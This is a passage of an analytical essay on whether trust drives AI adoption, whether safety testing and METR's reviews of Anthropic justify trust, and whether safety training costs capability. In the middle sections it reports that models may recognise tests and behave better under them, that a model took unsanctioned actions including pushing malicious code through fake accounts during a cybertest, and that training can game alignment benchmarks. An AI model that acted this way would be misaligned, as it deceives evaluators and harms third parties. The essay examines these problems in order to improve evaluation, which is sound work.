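Davis's 1989 model would predict this. But the comparison may understate trust's influence. An answer saves less time if someone has to check it line by line, so distrust can make a tool less useful. If some of trust's influence works through usefulness, an analysis that holds usefulness fixed attributes that part to usefulness instead.

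The university's own rules on AI provide a more direct test of the four-step argument, which assumes that reassurance leads to trust and trust leads to use. People who found the rules clear trusted AI more (0.223), but with trust held fixed, they didn't use it more (−0.002). Even if clear rules cause trust and trust causes use, the effect of clear rules on use through trust would be about 0.02 of a standard deviation (0.223 × 0.106), too small for anyone to notice.

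Trust plays a larger role in other studies. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) covers 934 people and reports a coefficient of 0.308 between trust and how often they use AI. It adjusts for age, education, work and internet experience, but not for usefulness, which may account for some of the effect it attributes to trust. In *Supporting creative agency*, a study of art students, trust was the strongest correlate of the intention to use generative AI, at 0.425.

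The largest figure comes from medicine. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled the results of earlier studies on systems that advise clinicians about their patients. Intention to use the systems had a correlation of 0.73 with trust and 0.66 with the expectation that they would improve the clinician's performance. The margins of error overlap, so trust is at least as strong a predictor as expected usefulness, but not clearly a stronger one.

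The figures of 0.73 for clinicians and 0.106 for students aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that trust matters seven times as much to clinicians. The 0.73 is a plain correlation, which holds nothing else fixed, and the researchers adjusted it upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires. It also measures what clinicians intend to do, and people don't always do what they intend. Trust probably does matter more to clinicians, though, because a clinician who follows bad advice can injure a patient, while a student who gets a poor summary can ask for another one.

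People's stated trust in AI may not match how they treat a given answer. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* reports an experiment whose exploratory analyses found no significant link between stated trust and how much ChatGPT's name on an answer changed people's acceptance of it.

### Why these studies can't show which causes which

Nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional, meaning each person answered all the questions at one time. They show that trust and use go together, but not whether trust leads to use, use leads to trust, or something else leads to both.

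A correlation between trust and use can be misleading, as a hypothetical case shows. A hundred people who trust a chatbot equally try it out of curiosity. Fifty ask about topics it handles well, get good answers, come to trust it and keep using it. The other fifty get nonsense, stop because it is no use to them, and distrust it afterwards. A year later, a pollster finds that all the users trust AI and none of the non-users do. Trust had nothing to do with who tried the chatbot, and a campaign to raise it beforehand would have changed nothing, though the pollster might well recommend one.

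Braun and Khafizov ran their analysis in both directions. The coefficient was 0.106 with trust as a predictor of use and 0.108 with use as a predictor of trust. These results don't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust, and the researchers rightly don't choose between the two explanations. NORC is less careful. It says its figures suggest that trust and use "reinforce one another" and that familiarity appears to build confidence. This may be true, but its survey measured trust only once, in November 2025, and the data fit the example of the invented chatbot just as well.

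*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and measured their trust in AI, their use of it and their willingness to adopt it in future. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, while those whose comparisons made it seem warm and competent trusted it more. The comparisons accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt. A person's general impression of AI may therefore influence both trust and willingness to adopt, without either one causing the other, though here too each person answered only once.

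To do better, researchers would have to measure trust before people take up AI and then follow them, or raise some people's trust at random and see whether they use AI more. Repeated surveys of the public allow a cruder check, since trust and use should have risen together if growing trust had been driving the growth in use. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues also surveyed in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71% in about two years. Over the same period, people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of those countries. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used AI rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while confidence in it stayed at 46%.

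So the spread of AI in those years can't have come from rising trust. It may have come from better products, free access, or employers buying it. Trust may still matter, because use might have grown even faster if people had trusted AI more.

In comparisons between countries, trust and use do go together. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Gillespie suggests that both figures are higher because AI offers people in poorer countries relatively more, which gives them more reason to use it and to think well of it. If she is right, the higher use may not be a result of the higher trust.

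Like many others in this field, she also says that the public's trust is "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". Her own figures don't refute this, because people may use AI they distrust for a few years and then drop it. A survey from early 2025 can't show whether they will, but nearly two years later Americans, at least, were using more AI.

### When checking can replace trust

It may seem irrational to use a tool one doesn't trust. A little arithmetic shows that it often isn't.

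Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a small piece of code. A right answer saves her 10 minutes (*b*), an error she misses loses her 90 minutes later (*L*), and checking the code takes 3 minutes (*c*). Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. Assume that her check catches every error, that she throws wrong answers away, and that she neither gains nor loses time if she doesn't use AI.

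If she uses the code unchecked, she gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. On average this pays if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, that is, if *p* > *L*/(*b* + *L*).

If she checks first, she gains *b* with probability *p* and spends *c* every time. This pays if

*pb* − *c* > 0, that is, if *p* > *c*/*b*.

On her numbers, using the model without checking its answers saves her time only if it is right more than 90% of the time. If she checks them, it only has to be right more than 30% of the time. With a model that is right 60% of the time, she saves 3 minutes on average if she checks and loses 30 if she doesn't. So she has good reason to use this model every day, even though it would be foolish to rely on its answers unchecked.

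Checking is still better than unchecked use above 90%, as long as the expected loss from errors, (1 − *p*)*L*, is larger than *c*. In this example, that holds until the model is right about 97% of the time. At 95%, she gains 6.5 minutes with checking and 5 without.

Trust can also be unnecessary because mistakes do little harm. If an unnoticed error wastes only 2 minutes, as it might when she wants ideas for a birthday present, using the model's answers unchecked saves her time on average if the model is right more than 17% of the time. Much everyday chatbot use is probably like this.

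The result depends heavily on how well she checks. If she misses one error in five, she loses an average of 18 minutes per wrong answer, and the threshold above which checked use is worthwhile rises from 30% to 75%. Some people cannot check at all. A patient who asks what a rash means would need a doctor to verify the answer, and seeing the doctor costs more than the chatbot's answer is worth. The patient must then either trust the AI or not use it, as in step 1.

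People check AI output less than they should by this arithmetic. Melbourne Business School reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% have made mistakes at work because of AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58% of daily users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Kyle Dropp of Morning Consult, which conducted the survey, said Americans were using AI for decisions about health, money and the law but "trust hasn't caught up to usage".

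These users evidently did not wait for anyone to show them that the system was safe. A defender of Nadella might answer that they do trust AI, whatever they tell pollsters, because they have made themselves vulnerable to its mistakes, and Mayer and colleagues' definition partly supports this. But if unchecked use counts as proof of trust, "people use only what they trust" is true of such use by definition, and a company can learn nothing from the claim about how to win customers.

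### Letting AI act

Delegating to a model means letting it act without checking its work. If the programmer's model is right 80% of the time, on average she gains 5 minutes each time she checks its code but loses 10 each time she lets it deploy code unchecked. She should therefore use the model but not delegate to it, even though her opinion of it is the same in both cases. So we should expect far more use than delegation, even if nobody especially fears autonomous machines.

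YouGov found that 28% of Britons trusted AI for information, but only 14% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. (YouGov's summary gives 18% for the second figure, but its detailed results show 1% trusting it a lot and 13% somewhat.) Asked to choose from a list of tasks they would never trust AI with, 72% chose acting on their behalf without approval for each action. Developers show a similar pattern. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can check it quickly, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where mistakes reach customers.

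EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) is more optimistic about delegation. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, for instance to buy things or manage their money. Asked about possible future uses, 36% wanted AI to redeem discounts and loyalty offers for them automatically, but only 14% wanted it to make investment decisions for them. Willingness to delegate seems to depend a great deal on the stakes, although another 53% wanted AI to assist with investment decisions.

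In the countries EY calls "pioneer markets", 94% of people use AI and 24% have delegated to it, compared with 77% and 11% in the markets it calls lagging. Proportionally, delegation varies much more than use. People in the pioneer markets also feel more positive about AI, but this doesn't show that delegation depends on trust. EY chose the pioneers by scoring each market on use, delegation and sentiment, so all three were bound to be higher there.

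When the stakes are high, people are reluctant to rely on AI alone, even if the evidence favours it. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to imagine that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone and 14% on the human alone, while 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust. It could equally be good sense, since a radiologist might catch some of the tumours that the AI misses. In the earlier hospital example, a good test result might be enough for the hospital to adopt the diagnostic assistant, but not enough to persuade patients that it should work alone.

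### When other people bear the risk

The programmer both benefits from a right answer and suffers from a wrong one. When a bank uses AI to assess loans, the bank saves money, but a wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the loss. The bank's *L* may be close to zero, which would make even a mediocre system profitable, while the applicant may have no *b*.

People accept AI as a tool but object to letting it make decisions about them. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all. As an assistant, AI was acceptable to 34% in hiring and 26% in parole decisions. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program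 was their direct supervisor.

These attitudes only stop adoption if the people who hold them can choose whether AI is used. A job applicant can't easily refuse to let software read her application, and often doesn't know that it will. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, in which 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

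Employers can also make people use AI whether they trust it or not. Among employed Americans in the Rutgers survey, 44% used AI for work and 31% said their job required it. If everyone required to use AI does so, about seven in ten workplace users are required to. In an earlier survey of New Jersey, Rutgers found this requirement most common among people with graduate degrees, at 44%. Pressure can also be informal. Half of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI.

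Workplace AI fits Mayer and colleagues' observation that a powerful boss can get people to cooperate without trust. A software company that sells to an employer needs to win over only a few managers, and every employee then counts as a user. This is real adoption and brings in real money, but the user count doesn't show what the staff think of the tool. Trust may matter later, if employees quietly avoid the tool or spend so long rechecking its work that the employer sees no benefit.

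### People who stay away, and communities that refuse

About half of American adults don't use chatbots. According to Pew research reported by The Next Web (2026), 60% of these non-users say the reason is a lack of interest. Distrust is therefore not the usual reason they give, and a safety test report is unlikely to interest someone who has no use for a chatbot.

Distrust limits how much people use AI. King's College London found that 42% of British adults deliberately restrict their use. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by preferring their existing way of working (22%). Members of Generation Z were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. A company that counts only its active users will miss this, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes but never shares her bank statements with it still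 counts as active.

Sometimes a public body decides whether people can use AI. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These are clear cases of institutions stopping use among people who might gladly have continued. The bans were in line with public opinion. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier.

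Teachers may object to AI even when they trust its answers. A chatbot that writes a perfect essay may be a bigger problem for them than one that makes mistakes, because the pupil learns nothing and the teacher can't tell. If that is the worry, making the system more reliable would strengthen the case for a ban. A safety test would help only if it measured the system's effect on pupils' learning.

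Data centres house the computers that AI runs on, and Americans oppose building one in their own community by 65% to 24%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. A person could trust AI completely and still object for any of these reasons. However, the pollsters offered only those three, so opponents could not cite distrust of AI. Attitudes to AI probably do play some part, since two thirds of the daily AI users in the Washington AI Network survey favoured a local data centre.

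## Does safety testing give people good reason to trust an AI system?

A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash can't check the answer, so they need some other reason to rely on it. According to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, a safety test provides one. Economists worked out long ago when a test can give a buyer reason to trust a product.

### When buyers cannot see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers. In the end there may be no good cars for sale, even though plenty of people would pay for one.

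The same could happen to the vendors of diagnostic assistants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the assistants on the market are safe. A safe one is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply. An unsafe one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price the vendors of safe assistants lose money and leave. Once hospitals realise that only unsafe assistants remain, they will pay only $20,000.

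Now add a test. Let *s* be the share of assistants that are safe, *a* the chance that a safe one passes and *b* the chance that an unsafe one passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an assistant is safe, given that it passed, is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass the test, a pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 90%. The hospital will then pay up to about $92,000, and vendors of safe systems can return to the market. If 80% of unsafe systems pass, a pass raises the probability only to 54%, and the hospital will pay about $63,000, which is still too little for those vendors.

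The hospital also has to believe the result. Suppose *b* is 10% again, but the hospital suspects that two in three vendors whose assistants fail would announce a pass anyway. An announced pass then raises the probability that the assistant is safe to only 58%, and the safe vendors are priced out again. A test therefore gives people reason to trust a system only if an unsafe system would probably fail it and they have reason to believe the reported result.

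The real market for AI has not collapsed, partly because users can see some of the quality for themselves. After a week with a chatbot, a user knows whether its recipes work, but not whether a clever stranger could get it to reveal her files, or what it does in one conversation in a million. Tests would be most valuable for these hidden qualities, which are also the hardest to test. Akerlof mentioned guarantees as another remedy. These can work without a test, because a vendor who must pay for every tumour its assistant misses has a reason not to sell a bad one.

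### Developers, outside testers and certifiers

A developer is in the best position to design a test that an unsafe system would fail, because it has the model, the training records and staff who know the system's weak points. But it also profits from a pass and can choose which results to publish. An unsafe system with an even chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 97% chance of passing at least one, and the developer could publish only that result.

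People have more reason to believe a tester that the developer doesn't control, but outside testers often have less information. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. In its June summary, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

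A certificate reduces the findings of a safety test to a mark that buyers can understand without reading a report. But the mark doesn't show how thorough the test was, and it may stay on the product after an update has changed the model. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed preferences over who should issue certificates, with some support for letting developers certify themselves.

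None of these arrangements works well if the system can recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, even if nobody intended it to.

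In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the company's alignment tests, which look for aims the developer did not intend. METR doubted that the tests were sensitive enough to catch a model that knew it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

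Better results in a safety test are little reason to trust newer models elsewhere if they behaved better only because they knew they were being tested. In a UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they knew they were in a test.

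Cotra (2026) argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. For the most serious risks, nobody knows the value of *b* in the formula, so nobody can say how much passing a test should reassure people.

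### What METR made of Anthropic's assurances

Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

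METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the case for it. This matters because if a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, it may stop being safe when its developer makes it more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

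Jurkovic and colleagues described their own review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, which is to its credit given what they wrote. Even so, a company's power to veto reviews makes the published ones less informative as a group, because readers never learn about those it blocks.

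In METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, the reviewers said they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that there was very low catastrophic risk from a model automating research and development.

A further review in November covered the same subject in the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two, and that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers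 couldn't tell from it how close the judgement had been. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public could not check METR's work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore have to judge whether METR itself is trustworthy.

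Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that safety testing does not give people good reason to trust an AI system. METR, which evaluates AI models, discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

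Anthropic has since given METR more access. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says that since 15 October six METR staff have been able to use the company's internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's record of published criticism is also a fairly good answer to the charge that it is too friendly to be useful, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its supervisors.

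In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also defended the company by listing safety steps that cost it business, including strong safeguards against biological misuse. Like the delay of the first Claude, these steps are evidence of the company's motives, but they do not show that its alignment tests would catch a misaligned model, which was what METR doubted.

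### Do labels and explanations raise trust?

Few customers will read a METR review. Researchers have therefore looked at whether simpler signals, such as a label, affect people's trust.

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss population. They asked about low-stakes uses of AI, such as planning a route, and high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval. A label showing that auditors had approved the AI raised both trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked. The survey measured what people said they would do, and did not test whether labels helped them tell good AI from bad.

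Other results are less encouraging. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of programs that give investment advice, cites experiments from 2008 and 2024 in which labels had no effect on trust, and one from 2020 in which labels helped only when people thought the system fell below a certain level of trustworthiness. It also mentions a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called professional certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In its subtitle, the study asks whether mathematical proof that such a program works correctly is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior".

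*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, found the opposite pattern. A label warning that the AI was sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear, reduced people's trust in its moral character by 0.18 of a standard deviation and their trust in its performance by 0.11. People also said they were less likely to use it again, but the labels had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A plain notice that they were dealing with AI made no detectable difference to their perceptions. This experiment comes closer to measuring calibrated trust, because the participants had a good reason to rely on the AI less.

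Explanations are another way to reassure people. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Two thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

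A case described by Atf and Lewis suggests that who made a system can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Residents of a district in Vienna helped develop a tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. They appreciated its careful explanation of how it calculated the figures, but this barely affected whether they intended to use it. They trusted the tool largely because it was made by researchers rather than a profit-seeking company.

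### Medicines, aircraft and cars

People who want more AI testing often point to industries where testing is routine. At the end of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a podcast series with experts from several such fields, host Kathleen Sullivan offered "testing builds trust" as a lesson. If testing alone explained the trust in those fields, one would expect the tests to have come first.

Americans bought huge quantities of untested medicines in the nineteenth century. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic that its maker had not tested for toxicity, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence that drugs were safe before they were sold. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

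However, the tests may have later enlarged the market. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who took part in Microsoft's series, has argued that drug regulation helps to create confidence as well as removing bad products. Doctors are more willing to prescribe a new drug if they know that a regulator has screened out useless ones, which is an example of Akerlof's mechanism. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft cites Carpenter's point that drug trials also establish whether a drug works and at what dose. A sugar pill would pass a test of safety alone, but nobody would have a reason to take it.

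Craig Deckard also writes that drug companies don't always carry out the follow-up studies that regulators require after approval, partly because the regulators have limited resources for enforcement. Software security has relied less on testing before release and more on outsiders who find flaws later and report them, sometimes for a reward. She thinks AI needs checks both before and after release.

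Aviation fits the argument better. Leaders of the young American airline industry asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they believed passengers would otherwise stay away. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the government began to certify aircraft and license pilots, and passenger numbers rose steeply over the next few years. Better aircraft and the excitement over Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing in 1927 also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to certification.

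A safety certificate can also be wrong, even when it comes from a testing system that passengers generally have good reason to trust. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The agency then grounded the model for 20 months.

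Car crash ratings came even later. The American government began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s, when most households had owned a car for decades. Euro NCAP, an independent European programme, published its first ratings in 1997. The Rover 100 received one star, and Rover dropped it within about a year. Carmakers had complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so that year. The ratings changed which cars people bought and how companies built them, but had little effect on whether people drove. Because most people in many countries already use AI, crash ratings may be the best guide to what AI tests can achieve.

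### Tested and still distrusted

Genetically modified food shows that a good record in tests may not produce trust. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed almost 900 publications on modified crops for their report *Genetically Engineered Crops*, and found no convincing evidence that foods from these crops were less safe to eat than other foods. *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (2020), a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories, found that a median of 48% of people thought such foods unsafe and 13% thought them safe.

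Some of this distrust has little to do with the food itself. Modified foods reached British shops in 1996. That same year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, so further assurances from officials did little to persuade anyone. Many people also objected to large seed companies' control over farming, or thought that modifying plants was wrong in itself, and a feeding study can't settle either question. The benefits went mostly to farmers, so shoppers had little to gain by changing their minds.

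Distrust of genetically modified food affected adoption very differently in the United States and Europe. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land, and Americans eat the products whether they trust them or not. In Europe, supermarkets and governments rejected modified food on the public's behalf. AI shares several of these features. Many objections to it concern jobs, corporate power and schools, and institutions often decide whether people will use it.

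### Testing safety and performance together

The best test of a medical AI so far is a Swedish trial that measured both benefits and risks. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. The AI system scored each scan for risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026).

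| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI produced no more false alarms than screening without it, and interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading work. The main measure of safety here is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include cancers that screening missed. There were 12% fewer of these cancers with AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that AI caused screening to miss many more cancers.

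The true gain is probably smaller than these percentages. The groups were nearly the same size and should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Without AI, doctors would have found some of the extra cancers in later years, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, a hospital can learn more from this trial than from a benchmark, because it tested radiologists and software working together on real patients. Craig Deckard similarly argues that tests of a model alone miss risks that depend on where people use it. The trial does not support leaving radiologists out, and few Americans wanted that when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about scans.

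Where no such trial exists, a regulator can widen permission gradually. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the rules described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

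These numbers show roughly how much trust each stage justifies. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That limit may be good enough for acne cream but would be alarming for chemotherapy. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, but renewing a prescription that a doctor has chosen is easier than choosing one.

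### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks campaigns to increase trust have the wrong aim. She argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in a 2013 TED talk that people should want more trustworthiness, and then trust in those who deserve it. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him a great deal, and he stole their money. A company that wants to be trusted should therefore give people evidence to judge whether it is competent, honest and reliable, and accept that some will decide not to trust it.

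O'Neill also warned that audits and targets can harm the work they are supposed to check, because professionals start working to meet the targets. Cotra has much the same worry about training models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

A passed test can also make people too trusting. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of the radiologists could see the scans for themselves. The experiment didn't vary whether the system had a certificate, but a certificate probably wouldn't have made them more suspicious.

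Overtrust can cancel out a real improvement. Suppose a hospital's assistant misses five of 50 cancers, and a radiologist who doesn't much trust it rereads the scans and finds four of those five. One patient goes undiagnosed. The vendor then improves the assistant so that it misses only four, and it passes a fair and demanding test. If the radiologist now rereads less carefully and finds just one of the four, three patients go undiagnosed instead of one.

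## Does training a model to be safe make it less capable?

When a safety test uncovers a fault, the developer has to change the model, which may make it worse at other work. Step 4 of the argument covers only the test. To measure the effect of the change, researchers score a model on hard problems, train it to be safe and then score it again. They have done this many times since 2021, with results ranging from a small gain in capability to the loss of two thirds of a model's reasoning score.

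### How safety training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a program runs through a huge collection of web pages, books and code and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model can continue a recipe for soup or for nerve gas, and has no particular tendency to refuse either.

Safety training adjusts the same weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests, writes a good answer to each (a refusal, if the request is about nerve gas) and makes those answers more probable. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic did it:

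1. Paid workers chat with a model and see two possible replies at each turn. Some ask for help and pick the more helpful reply. Others try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful one.
2. The researchers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which reply people would judge better.
3. The first model answers new requests, the preference model scores the answers, and the program adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

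The two kinds of choice conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance at predicting the other, so they trained on a mixture of both.

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, add a training stage that rewards correct solutions to maths and programming problems. Later training does not automatically preserve what the model learned earlier. The model uses the same weights for algebra and for refusing requests, so a change that makes refusals more likely may make it worse at algebra.

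### The safety tax and the trade-off curve

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formula for the damage. Let *J* be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems. The effect of safety training is

*Δ* = *J*(after) − *J*(before).

The safety tax is the number of points a model's score drops after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. A model that scored 90 before and 84 after has a tax of 6 points, while one that went from 90 to 91 has none. The result depends on which problems the researchers choose, since training may harm a model's coding without affecting its knowledge of history.

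When a developer applies one safety method more and more strongly, the model usually refuses more harmful requests but solves fewer problems. How much capability it loses depends on the method. A better method keeps more capability at the same level of safety, and a worse one can keep less. A large loss of capability for a small gain in safety therefore doesn't prove that the two conflict in principle, though it does matter to a developer that has no better method.

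### Early results

Researchers first discussed this possible loss of capability as an "alignment tax". Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested for one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* without retraining their models, which had between 13 million and 52 billion weights. They placed 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. Small models then did worse on language and coding tests, presumably because the extra text confused them, but large models did about as well as before. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

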